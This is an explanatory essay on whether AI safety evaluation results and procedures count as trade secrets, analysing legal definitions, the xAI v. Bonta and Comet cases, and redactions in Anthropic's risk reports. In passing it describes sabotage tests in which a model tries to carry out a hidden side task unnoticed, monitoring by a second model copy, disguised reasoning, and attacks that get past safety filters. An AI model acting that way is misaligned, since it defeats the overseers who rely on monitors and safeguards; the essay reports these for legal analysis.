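# Whether AI safety evaluation results and procedures qualify as trade secrets

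## What a trade secret is, and what AI safety evidence consists of

A trade secret is information that is secret, that has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. The formula for Coca-Cola is the standard example. Companies that develop advanced AI models hold a lot of information that might fit this definition, including information about the models' dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether the filters around it withstand attack. Safety evidence is everything a developer produces when it assesses such dangers. Developers publish some of this evidence and withhold the rest, often by redacting documents, which means removing passages before publication. One reason they give is commercial secrecy.

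A developer that blacks out a paragraph of a safety report and marks it "trade secret" usually does not have to prove that claim unless there is a lawsuit. In a lawsuit, it would have to show that its rivals do not know the information and could not easily find it out, that the information is valuable for that reason, and that the company took reasonable care to keep it secret.

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions of its own accord. It gave the unredacted text to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redactions. Anthropic had labeled four of them "intellectual property protection" and the fifth a matter of public safety. METR found the labels mostly apt, although one of the four passages was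 commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It also thought that publishing any of the five would disadvantage Anthropic somewhat and add little to the public's understanding of the risk.

METR's review is a useful outside check, but it does not establish whether the redacted material qualifies as a trade secret. METR asked whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's. The legal definitions of a trade secret include no such balancing test, and "commercially sensitive" is a looser standard than any of them.

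### The definitions side by side

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court and relies on the definition at 18 U.S.C. 1839(3). Nearly every state has enacted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model statute amended in 1985, with some variations, as Villasenor (2025) noted in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the model statute with its drafters' comments. California's definition, at section 3426.1(d) of its Civil Code (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*), is especially relevant because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there. Article 2(1) of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), sets a common definition for the member states.

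| | Federal statute | Uniform Act | California | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Not "generally known" and not "readily ascertainable through proper means" | Not "generally known" and not "readily ascertainable by proper means" | Not "generally known to the public" or to others who could profit from it | Not "generally known among or readily accessible to" people who normally deal with such information |
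| Value | "independent economic value, actual or potential," from secrecy | Same as federal | Same as federal | "commercial value because it is secret" |
| Protection | "reasonable measures" by the owner | "efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances" | Same as Uniform Act | "reasonable steps under the circumstances" by whoever lawfully controls it |

All four texts share the same core, though lawyers count its parts differently. The federal statute has two lettered conditions because it combines secrecy and value in one. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, separates them and so lists three. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* lists four because it also counts "information" as an element.

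That last element is rarely an obstacle. The federal definition covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, and lists methods, techniques and procedures as examples. Test results plainly fit this definition, as does the way a developer ran the test. If safety evidence fails to qualify, it will fail on secrecy, value or protection.

The differences in wording affect whom the information must be secret from. Until 2016 the federal text measured secrecy against "the public". Congress then replaced that phrase with a reference to people who could profit from the information, which in practice mostly means competitors. The drafters' comment in the WIPO text gives the example of a metal-casting method that is unknown to the general public but well known to foundries, and so is not a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a prompting trick that every AI laboratory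 already uses is not a trade secret, even if no one else knows it.

The other difference is in how states treat information that is easy to discover. California and Oregon left the words "readily ascertainable" out of their definitions, according to *Anything but Uniform* (2015), a survey of state variations by the law firm Snell & Wilmer. So an owner suing under California law need not show, as part of the definition, that the information was hard to find out. In Alabama, a defendant wins if the information was readily available from public sources, even if the defendant got it from the owner. New Jersey law rules out the corresponding defense. This could matter a good deal for AI, since anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale and learn something about how it behaves.

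### How anyone comes to decide that a secret exists

None of these definitions requires the owner to register the information or have an official examine it first, as a patent applicant must. Information qualifies as a trade secret for as long as the facts fit the definition. Sprankling describes this as a low threshold in exchange for fragile protection: a patent holder has a monopoly for a fixed term, whereas the owner of a trade secret can lose it as soon as others work it out for themselves.

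Most claims of trade secrecy are therefore never tested. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, makes this point about AI developers. Often only a court confirms that something is a trade secret, and until then a company has an incentive to claim secrecy even in doubtful cases. Hattingh argues that if the law offers no way to contest a redaction, it in effect presumes that the redaction is valid. This seems right, so a "trade secret" label on a redacted paragraph is weak evidence that the paragraph contains one.

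When a dispute reaches court, the burden of proof falls on the party claiming the secret. In the United States, the owner must prove each element. In the EU, a court asked for an urgent order can require the applicant to produce evidence that a trade secret exists. Villasenor distinguishes holding trade secret rights from asserting them, since a company that sues must describe its secret in enough detail for the defendant to answer.

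An owner who proves that a trade secret exists must also show misappropriation, meaning wrongful taking, use or disclosure. Under the U.S. Code, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came by improper means such as theft, bribery, deception or breach of a duty of confidence. For example, an engineer who copies a developer's secret grading code on the way to a new job has misappropriated it. Using or disclosing a secret without consent also counts if the person knew or should have known that it was obtained by improper means or under a duty to keep it secret. A narrower provision covers secrets learned by accident or mistake. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are expressly lawful, so a rival may write equivalent code from scratch.

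The remedies are those of a dispute between private parties. A court can order the wrongdoer to stop and can award the owner's losses plus any unjust gain. If the taking was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the taking or should have discovered it.

Trade secret law gives the owner no general right to refuse when someone with legal authority asks for the information, and a legislature does not steal test results by ordering developers to publish them. The federal statute does not affect the lawful release of records by government employees under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to agency files. The European Union directive likewise preserves any rule that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to the authorities,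 and it has separate exceptions for journalism and whistleblowing. The US Constitution puts some limits on forced disclosure, but those limits are separate from the definition of a trade secret. Any right a developer has to black out part of a legally required report must come from outside trade secret law, for example from the clause in California's transparency law that permits trade secret redactions. A developer that publishes a report voluntarily needs no such right. It can leave out whatever it likes, and calling the omitted material a trade secret only explains why it did so.

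Whether any court has applied these definitions to AI safety evaluations remains an open question as of December 2026. Hattingh's September 2025 article cites no ruling that did, and the two court decisions in it concern pesticide data and tobacco ingredients. Sprankling reports that nobody had yet sued over a secret that an AI system generated, but that is a different question. Neither author set out to survey court rulings on safety testing, and Hattingh's article is more than a year old, so such a ruling may still exist.

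### The evidence itself

An AI safety evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluation result is the outcome of the test, at any level of detail from a one-line conclusion to the score on each question. The evaluation procedure is how the developer built, ran and scored the test.

Developers publish this material in a few standard forms. A system card is a report released with a new model, and it usually includes safety test results. A safety framework is a standing document on how the developer assesses and manages severe risks across its models. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a section headed "Publication and Redactions" in the version in effect from July 2026. Anthropic also issues risk reports, in which it argues at length that its models are safe enough. Most leading developers adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.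 California then regulated them through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

Trade secret law protects information, and a single report can contain both plainly public information and information that may be secret. The type of document therefore matters little to the legal question, and sorting safety evidence by content is more helpful. Seven categories cover most of it.

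*Headline conclusions* are the overall findings of an assessment. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model, meaning actions contrary to its developers' intentions, was "very low but not negligible". Developers usually publish such conclusions, but Hattingh argues that the mere fact that a company has achieved some capability could be a trade secret in the right circumstances.

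The conclusions are based on *detailed scores and transcripts*. A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test run, and developers accumulate a great many of them. In 2026, while investigating test runs that turned out to have internet access, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

*Test items and datasets* are the questions, tasks and simulated environments that a developer uses to test its models. After security incidents during Anthropic's testing, members of Congress asked the company for the task prompts given to the models and for what the models' written reasoning showed. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists both among the questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully.

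*Elicitation and scoring methods* are the know-how of testing. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the most a model can do. Scoring can be equally complex. In one set of tests, Anthropic had Claude monitor another copy of itself, created situations in which a disloyal model might overlook bad behavior, and used an older Claude model to grade most of the results. METR criticized the elicitation in another part of the report that describes these tests, because the evidence on how well the model could disguise its reasoning did not draw on strong methods such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

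*Safeguard designs* describe the measures that stop a model from causing or assisting harm, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists sections on how the company monitors its coding agent and secures its model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model. Another entry reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot tell what the appendix covers.

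*Findings of failure or weakness* can concern a safeguard or the test itself. As an example involving a safeguard, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking an Anthropic pipeline in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company kept specific weaknesses out of the public report so that they would not enter search indexes and training data. This security reason would hold even if the information had no commercial value. As an example involving a test, Anthropic privately told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than the published figures suggested.

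The last category is *records of decisions and incidents*, which show who approved a release and why, why a threshold changed, and what went wrong and when. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points to an incident that Anthropic redacted from its August 2026 risk report. The article also describes a change in the company's threshold for novel weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new threshold is public, but the internal discussion that led to it would belong in this category.

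The categories overlap in practice, especially in transcripts. One transcript might contain the test item, show how the evaluators elicited the model's responses, and record a safeguard failing. A developer that calls the whole transcript a trade secret is making several claims, and a court could accept one and reject the others.

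## Identifying the secret and showing that it is not already known

A company that sues over a trade secret must identify the secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. This requirement, which lawyers call particularity, lets the defendant respond to the accusation and stops the owner from using a broad label to claim information that rivals and former employees are free to use.

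A company claiming a trade secret must describe it precisely. In *IMAX v. Cinema Technologies* (1998), IMAX claimed the design of its film projector as a secret, including every dimension and tolerance. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because IMAX never listed the actual measurements.

A developer that claimed "our evaluation methods" as its secret would be in a worse position than IMAX was, because every large AI developer has evaluation methods and they have a lot in common. Staff write or buy a set of tasks, give the model instructions and tools, let it try each task several times, and have people or another model grade the answers. Nobody can own that common procedure as a secret, so the claim would have to say what the developer does beyond it.

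Suppose the developer instead claims a single protocol for testing whether a model can help someone produce a dangerous virus. The description lists the 180 laboratory problems in the test, the search tools available to the model, the number of attempts at each problem, the data used to fine-tune the model beforehand, and the grading rules. A defendant can then compare each item with the published literature. The number of attempts will probably be ordinary, but the problems and the training data may well be new. The developer could also claim the combination, since a set of familiar steps can be a secret if nobody else knows how they fit together, but it would have to explain how the steps fit together.

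When an owner must identify the secret depends on which law it sues under. California requires the owner to identify the secret before it can demand evidence from the other side. The federal statute has no such rule, and in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025) the same appeals court treated precision as a question usually decided after the parties have gathered evidence. A developer could therefore start a federal case with a fairly loose description, but would need a more precise one to win. Giving a precise description need not destroy the secret, because courts let parties file sensitive details under seal.

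An owner who claims a broad bundle of information as a trade secret can lose that claim even with strong evidence of misappropriation. In the Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), three senior engineers left Comet, which makes components for chip manufacturing, for a competitor. They took thousands of confidential files and delivered complete product designs in nine days. Comet first alleged twenty trade secrets and took five to trial. The trial judge threw out the one with the broadest label, "Comet's Manufacturing, Sales, and Pricing", before the jury could decide it.

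The jury awarded Comet $40 million on the rest, but in July 2026 the appeals court ordered a new trial, mainly because of a faulty jury instruction on whether others could easily have found out the information. The error was harder to excuse because Comet had grouped its information into secrets and put one total value on each, so the judges could not tell how much of the award was for material that a competitor could have learned lawfully. Comet's own brief described two of the secrets as a "vast library of information", much of which was impossible to reverse engineer, and so conceded that some of it could be. A developer that claims its entire evaluation suite as one trade secret would have the same problem.

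### The xAI case

*X.AI v. Bonta*, a case about training data, is the closest an AI developer has come to testing these rules on a transparency law. California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind their systems. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog that quotes the court's order at length, lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data.

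LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, pointed out that the statute does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be and that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance. xAI raised this uncertainty in its complaint. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company wondered whether it could simply name "the Internet" as a source or would have to name the Library of Congress or the websites of state and federal courts.

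xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, by its own description, gave away no trade secrets. It then applied for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that a model is only as good as its data, and that developers spend heavily to find good data, especially from sources that their competitors do not use. Publishing details about the datasets would hand rivals a "roadmap" for copying xAI's models or improving their own.

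xAI argued, among other constitutional claims, that the law would take its property without compensation. For that argument, it had to show that it had trade secrets under either California or federal law. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles and Riverside found that xAI probably could not show this based on its complaint.

The judge objected that xAI had disclosed too little about itself. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land (2026) reported that xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and had argued that the differences matter competitively. It had not alleged that any of its datasets was unique, that its datasets were meaningfully larger or smaller than its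 competitors', or that it cleaned data in a distinctive way. Without such facts, the judge could not separate xAI's secrets from what everyone in the field knows.

*Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for practicing lawyers, quotes the judge in xAI's case as saying that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). xAI's claim failed at this stage because the company pleaded it in a "generalized, abstract" way. The case is still going, and a fuller record could change the outcome.

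The law does not define how much detail it requires, so xAI could not easily specify what it would have to reveal. But xAI knows what is in its own datasets, and it could have told the judge, under seal if necessary, that it holds a particular collection that no rival has and that naming the source would lead rivals to it. Its failure to do so when the injunction depended on it suggests that it may have had no such collection, though its lawyers may simply have preferred to make a broader constitutional argument.

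xAI appealed on March 17, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. xAI filed its opening brief in May. MLex's summary of the brief, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), focuses on whether California has a good enough reason to compel disclosure of training data, which is a free speech question. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* also predicts that the appeal will depend on how strictly the judges apply the First Amendment.

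Outside groups filed briefs with the Ninth Circuit in July 2026. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a web page about one of those briefs, lists the briefing as ongoing, and CAIDP expected a decision later in the year. The court may well uphold or strike down the law on free speech grounds without clarifying what counts as a trade secret. For now, the March order is the most useful guide, though it is one trial judge's early view of a badly pleaded complaint.

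### From data summaries to safety summaries

Much of the judge's reasoning applies almost unchanged to safety evidence. Developers' tests overlap, as their datasets do. A company that objected to publishing a summary of its tests for biological or cyber risks would have to explain what in the summary its rivals did not already know. If it argued that evaluation methods in general are competitively sensitive, it would get the same response that xAI got to its argument about datasets.

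The more generally a developer describes its secret, the harder it is to show that the secret is not already known. For example, "We tested whether the model could help with biological weapons" describes something that every leading developer does. A more specific description of the same test, "We had outside virologists compare the model's advice with that of experts," still describes a familiar design. The description starts to include things that a competitor might not have only when the developer specifies the problems those virologists posed and how it trained the model before the test.

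Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares the state's data law, AB 2013, to an ingredient-label requirement, because the law does not force developers to hand over their datasets, algorithms or source code. The brief is making a free speech argument, but the comparison also applies to trade secrets. Coca-Cola lists its ingredients on every can and still keeps its formula secret. A developer can usually publish a safety summary without revealing its secrets either. LawAI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have published data summaries under AB 2013, so xAI's closest competitors evidently thought they could comply without ruinous losses. This is only mild evidence that disclosure leaves secrets intact, because they may have complied by being vague.

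Evaluation results differ from training data because each result is a fact about one particular model, while a summary of training data can describe material common to the whole industry. If a developer finds that its new model crosses the company's own threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, it can state that finding completely in one sentence, so a defendant could not complain that it did not know what the alleged secret was. The finding is also not general knowledge, at least until somebody outside the company tests the model.

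So identifying the secret with particularity is mostly a problem for claims about procedures. For results, the more serious question is whether outsiders can measure the same thing.

### What the field already knows

Whether something is "generally known" in safety testing depends on what other AI developers and the evaluators who work with them know. Both groups publish a lot. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations. A 2025 paper describes the design of SHADE-Arena, the sabotage test that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. System cards explain in outline how developers test for biological, cyber and other risks. Even xAI, while fighting disclosure in court, cited its published model card for Grok 4 Fast and its published safety framework.

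Publishing a paper discloses only what the paper contains. A paper can describe a test in general terms without revealing the test items. Many authors withhold the items because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Elicitation methods can also remain secret in their details. It is common knowledge that further training can bring out abilities that a model does not show when simply asked a question, but which training data works best for a particular dangerous ability, and how much of it an evaluator needs, may be known to only one company.

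A developer can lose a trade secret through what others publish, which it cannot control. In the Comet trial, an engineering expert testified for the defense that other companies' patents and product bulletins disclosed significant parts of what Comet claimed. He said one component had been in use for a long time and was something "everyone knew" a designer needed. Comet had kept its own files confidential, but that did not matter to this argument. Similarly, if an academic group publishes an elicitation technique that a developer has been using privately for a year, the developer loses the secret even though nobody took anything from it.

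An employer also cannot claim its employees' general skills as trade secrets. The engineers who left Comet took both files and years of industry experience, but only the files could support a claim. Someone who has built evaluations at one company knows how to write a task that a model cannot cheat on and roughly how many attempts give a stable score, and can use that knowledge at the next company. A former employer that sued would have to point to something more definite, such as the task files or a particular training recipe.

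Removing all this from today's evaluation practice probably still leaves many of the test items, datasets, code and exact settings, but few of the ideas. Testing is a young field in which people copy each other's methods quickly, so anything that can be explained in a paragraph is unlikely to remain exclusive for long.

### What others could easily find out

Information that nobody else knows can still fail the federal definition if it is "readily ascertainable". Under the instruction in the Comet trial, information is readily ascertainable if others could lawfully obtain, develop, reverse-engineer or compile it without "significant difficulty, effort, or expense".

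The instruction put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Comet had sued under both federal and California law, and the instruction followed California's rule, which treats ready ascertainability as a defense that the defendant must prove. Several days into the trial, Comet dropped its California claims to simplify matters. The judge left the instruction unchanged, even though the federal statute puts the burden on the owner. The Ninth Circuit held that this error required a new trial. One of the three judges dissented because Comet's evidence was strong enough for the jury to have reached the same verdict anyway. The dispute may continue, because in September 2026 Comet asked the Supreme Court for more time and attached the Ninth Circuit opinion to its request.

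The two laws also differ in what the parties have to prove. The federal test depends on what another expert in the field could have learned by proper means. Comet's lawyers repeatedly reminded the jury that XP had kept returning to the stolen documents and had not looked for the information in public sources. The appeals court considered this irrelevant. It would have been highly relevant under California law, where the defense is available only to a defendant that actually obtained the information lawfully.

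This matters in practice for safety evidence. Suppose an engineer leaves a developer with a spreadsheet showing how often its chatbot, already on sale, refuses various kinds of dangerous request, and her new employer uses the spreadsheet. Under the federal statute, the developer must prove that a competitor could not easily have produced similar figures by sending the chatbot the same kinds of request, which might be hard. Under California law, the new employer must show that it actually got its figures by sending those requests, and it cannot, because it used the spreadsheet. Since the big developers are mostly in California, they would have good reason to include a state claim and, unlike Comet, to keep it.

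Federal and California law both allow reverse engineering, which means starting from a product and working backward to learn how it is made or how it performs. A tester can do this with an AI model behind a website by sending it questions and studying the answers. This can reveal how the model scores on a public benchmark, which requests it refuses, and which rewordings get past the refusals.

How easily an outside tester can obtain the same result depends on the test. Running several hundred multiple-choice questions through a model takes little time or money. A trial comparing people who attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help needs participants, supervisors and months of work, so its outcome is hard to call readily ascertainable, even when anyone can buy access to the model. Attacks on safeguards fall in between. The METR staff member's attack on an Anthropic pipeline took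 three weeks of expert time, a significant effort, but someone else might find one of the same weaknesses by chance in an afternoon.

Outsiders cannot obtain some information however much they spend. They cannot query a model that the developer has not released, and they usually cannot query a version without safeguards. Developers often use such versions to measure dangerous capabilities, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. Outsiders also cannot see the internal monitoring that a developer applies to its own use of a model. Much of this does not apply to models with openly published weights, because anyone with the hardware can download one, train the refusals out of it and run any tests they like.

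Comet similarly argued that two of its secrets could not have been reverse engineered because they were in products that were not yet on sale at the time of the theft. The appeals court accepted that the products were unavailable but did not think this settled the matter, because the defense expert had relied largely on other companies' products that were already on the market. A developer with an unreleased model will probably face the same reply. If three competing models of about the same ability are on sale and all of them can find serious software flaws, a rival can guess that the unreleased one can too. The rival still would not know the model's score, or where it does unusually well or badly. But the broad finding might be easy to infer, and in that case only the details would be secret.

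Evaluation procedures are much harder to reverse engineer than results. Testing a released model reveals things about the model, but not how the developer tested it, which tasks it used, what it tried and abandoned, or where it set the passing threshold. Similarly, in Comet, a competitor could measure a part's dimensions by opening the box but could not get the company's private performance test data that way. Comet's expert testified that this data was "the key" to choosing the right components. The appeals court did not decide whether the data qualified as a trade secret and left the conflict between the experts to a new jury.

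### Terms of service that forbid testing

A developer might try to use a contract to protect information that outsiders could learn by testing its model. The terms of service for commercial models commonly forbid users to reverse engineer the model, get around its safeguards or use its answers to build a competing model. If those terms made outside testing improper, information available only through testing would not be ascertainable "through proper means", and the developer could sell a model while keeping its behavior a trade secret. Camilla Hrdy's article *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too* (2025) is named for the tension between selling a product and keeping its workings secret.

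The federal statute does not help the developer here, because it treats breach of a duty of secrecy as improper but reverse engineering as lawful. A clause that forbids reverse engineering restricts what a customer may do with the product, but it does not oblige the customer to keep the model's answers confidential, and the developer shows those answers to millions of people. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California dismissed a trade secret claim against a company that had allegedly reverse engineered software in breach of its license. Breaking the license might be a breach of contract, but it did not make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

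There is some authority on the other side. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website that gave them to anyone who asked. Another federal appeals court held that the public availability of each quote did not settle whether taking so many by automated means was improper. A developer could try to use this holding against a rival that sends a model millions of automated queries to map its behavior. The argument would be much weaker against a researcher who runs an ordinary benchmark.

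The terms may matter more under California's version of the rule. A defendant there must show that it got the information lawfully, so a company that broke a contract to run its tests would have to argue that the breach did not make its conduct unlawful. It could cite *Aqua Connect*, but that is a trial court decision and does not bind other judges.

Ordinary terms of service probably do not turn the observable behavior of a released model into a trade secret. If they did, any seller could make a secret of a product's visible features by adding a sentence to the small print, and the rule that permits reverse engineering would have little effect. The developer can still close the tester's account or sue for breach of contract. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so once a tester publishes the results, the developer cannot enforce its terms against everyone who reads the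 results.

An outside evaluator who gets early access to a model under an agreement to keep the findings confidential owes a duty of secrecy, and breaching that duty is an improper means under the statute. So a developer can let a few outsiders test an unreleased model without making the results readily ascertainable to its rivals.

### The same score before and after release

Consider a developer that gives its new model a test of how well it can troubleshoot experiments with dangerous viruses. The test items are private. The model answers 61% correctly, while human specialists average 40%. One month later the company puts the model on sale. (The figures are invented.)

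Before the release, the developer can make a strong case that the score is secret. The score is specific enough to meet the particularity requirement. Only employees and perhaps a few evaluators under confidentiality agreements have seen it, and no outsider can lawfully run the model. Rivals might suspect from other models on the market that the score will be high, but they would not know that it was 61%, or that the model was far better at some kinds of experiment than at others.

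A month after the release, whether the score is still secret depends on what the developer measured. If it tested the version that it now sells, anyone with an account can ask the model similar questions. An outsider without the private test items will not reproduce the 61% figure, so the developer could argue that the exact number remains secret. That argument is weak when a public test of the same skill shows a rival that the model outperforms specialists, which is practically the same information. If the developer reports the score in its system card, the argument fails because the score is then generally known.

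A trade secret claim over the evaluation results survives the model's release much better if the developer tested a version without safeguards. Customers who ask about dangerous viruses will mostly get refusals, which do not show what the model could have answered. Someone who gets past the safeguards learns only the minimum the model can do. The full score could remain hard to discover as long as the unprotected version stays inside the company.

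The date also matters differently in a lawsuit and in a redacted report. The jury in Comet had to decide whether the information was secret at the time of the misappropriation. The later sale of the model would not excuse a rival that bribed an employee for the score before the release, although the developer might recover less if the score would have stayed secret for only another month. A redaction, by contrast, keeps information from readers for as long as it stays in place. If the developer wrote a risk report before the release and redacted the score as a trade secret, that label could be accurate on the day of publication and wrong five weeks later.

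## Whether safety evidence has economic value because it is secret

A developer that has identified its secret and shown that rivals could not easily discover it must still prove that the secrecy is worth money. The federal statute's term for this is independent economic value. It is the hardest part of the definition for safety evidence to meet, because much of a safety finding's sensitivity has little to do with competitors.

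Many judges have treated the economic value requirement as a formality, reasoning that nobody guards or sues over worthless information. Sprankling calls the test "relatively easy to meet". *The Value in Secrecy* (Hrdy 2022) argues that this is a mistake. A company's best-kept secret might be worthless compared with what the rest of the industry knows, and companies may sue for reasons that have little to do with the information's value. Any value must also come from the secrecy. Hrdy found that some federal courts had begun to reject weak claims on this ground. Several later rulings have done the same, but others have not.

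### The argument, premise by premise

The case for economic value has four premises:

1. A rival could make use of the information.
2. The rival does not have it and could not easily get it.
3. The rival's ignorance gives the owner an advantage.
4. That advantage is of the kind the statute protects.

The premise that a rival lacks the information overlaps with the secrecy requirement. A federal plaintiff must prove secrecy, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in its account of the Comet case. So if a rival could copy half of a test suite from published papers, only the other half counts toward the value the suite has from being secret.

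Courts and scholars argue mostly about which advantages the statute protects. *Abandoning Trade Secrets* (Hrdy and Lemley, 2021) reports that commentators agree the drafters of the Uniform Act were codifying an older rule that a secret must give its owner a competitive advantage over those who do not know it. That rule is narrower than the word "economic", which could cover anything that affects a company's profits. The Supreme Court also described a trade secret's value as a competitive advantage in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. The EU's test of "commercial value because it is secret" is very similar, as *Independent Economic Value* (Hrdy, 2023) points out.

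The advantage can be small, as long as it is "more than trivial". It can come from an unfinished project, or from knowing what does not work. A factory's secret practice of painting racing stripes on its machines would still fail this test, an example Hrdy and Lemley borrow from the trade secret lawyer James Pooley. One of the Uniform Act's drafters gave a more realistic example, a mailing list that its owner has stamped "secret" but that gives no advantage over anyone.

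Hrdy sorts the ways a claim of value can fail into amount, causation, type and timing, and safety evidence can fail in all four. A pass on a routine test may be worth too little to qualify. The score of a model the company retired two years ago may have been valuable once, but the information must have value when somebody takes or uses it. Evidence that would merely embarrass the company may have the wrong type of value.

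The requirement that the value come from secrecy is less intuitive. A review of Hrdy's draft in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates it with a password, which has to stay secret but does not give its owner an edge over rivals. Some details of safeguards are similar. If a filter blocks questions about pathogens, the developer must hide the exact wording that slips past it, but a rival with a different model and filter gains little from knowing that wording. The developer therefore has a good security reason to withhold the wording but a poor trade secret claim. The filter's design is different because a rival could benefit from copying a design that catches more attacks or costs less to run.

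A developer whose model passes a safety test usually gains more by publishing the result than by keeping it secret, because customers and regulators want reassurance. A bad result is worth hiding, but mostly from the public and the authorities rather than from competitors. A bare finding that a model is safe or unsafe therefore tends to fail the requirement that a trade secret have economic value because it is secret. A developer has a stronger claim to its testing methods and to results that show how capable its model is.

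### Savings and head starts

The simplest way safety evidence can have economic value is by saving a rival money. A rival that obtains a complete evaluation procedure does not have to pay experts to write the tasks, check that each task has a solution, build the simulated computers on which the model works, or recruit human specialists for comparison. In a case that Sprankling cites, the Iowa Supreme Court asked whether a competitor would find the information useful and would have to spend money and time to reproduce it, and a good test suite meets both conditions.

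Owners often cite what they spent on development as evidence that their information has economic value because it is secret, and courts disagree about how much weight to give that evidence. In *Electro-Craft v. Controlled Motion* (1983), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the time and money a company had spent developing its motors did not establish a competitive advantage. The company also had to show that a competitor would need to spend about as much to produce a comparable motor. Hrdy and Lemley agree with this approach and criticize courts that simply infer value from development cost.

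A federal appeals court was more generous in *AvidAir v. Rolls-Royce* (2011), which concerned a manual for overhauling helicopter engines. The manual was mostly publicly available information, and AvidAir argued that it contained no engineering advance. According to the law firm Sunstein, the court replied that compilations are valuable because the effort and expense behind them give a competitive advantage. A developer whose test suite contains mostly familiar methods and some original work would cite this case.

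*Electro-Craft* has the better rule, because the statutory test is the value of the secrecy, and a company can spend a great deal on something that others could make cheaply. In *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, Dickinson similarly complains that courts let owners prove value in the abstract with evidence about themselves, such as development costs, and lose sight of competition. The difference matters for AI testing because the cost of duplication is falling. Sprankling expects AI to make much information easier to reproduce. If a rival's own model needs only a week to write and check tasks that took a developer's staff six months, the developer's old payroll records are weak evidence of what the rival would save.

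The time a rival saves by receiving a finished evaluation suite can be worth more than the money it saves. The rival might release its model months earlier, but only if testing was holding up the release. If it could have built its own tests while the model was still in training, the suite would not bring the release forward. A company that never intended to test for a particular danger gains nothing from a better way to test for it. Laws and safety frameworks that require testing therefore make evaluation procedures more valuable, because every competitor must then test before it can sell.

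A procedure can also improve the product. A more accurate test for biological risk might show a developer that it can loosen a filter that blocks legitimate scientists. McGuireWoods' *For What It's Worth* (2023) lists meeting a quality or safety standard among the benefits an owner can use to prove value. The whole benefit may sometimes lie in a single idea. Hattingh imagines a new and highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from the basic premise alone. Even a one-sentence description of that procedure would give the competitor most of the saving.

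Safety evidence does not keep its economic value indefinitely. Hrdy and Lemley quote a court's remark that in some industries "obsolescence is measured in seasons and not years". Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test of dangerous skills, the test provides little information, and a rival would not pay for it.

### What a result tells a rival

If evaluation results have value, it comes from what they reveal about the model or how the developer made it. They do not save a rival any testing, because each company has to test its own model.

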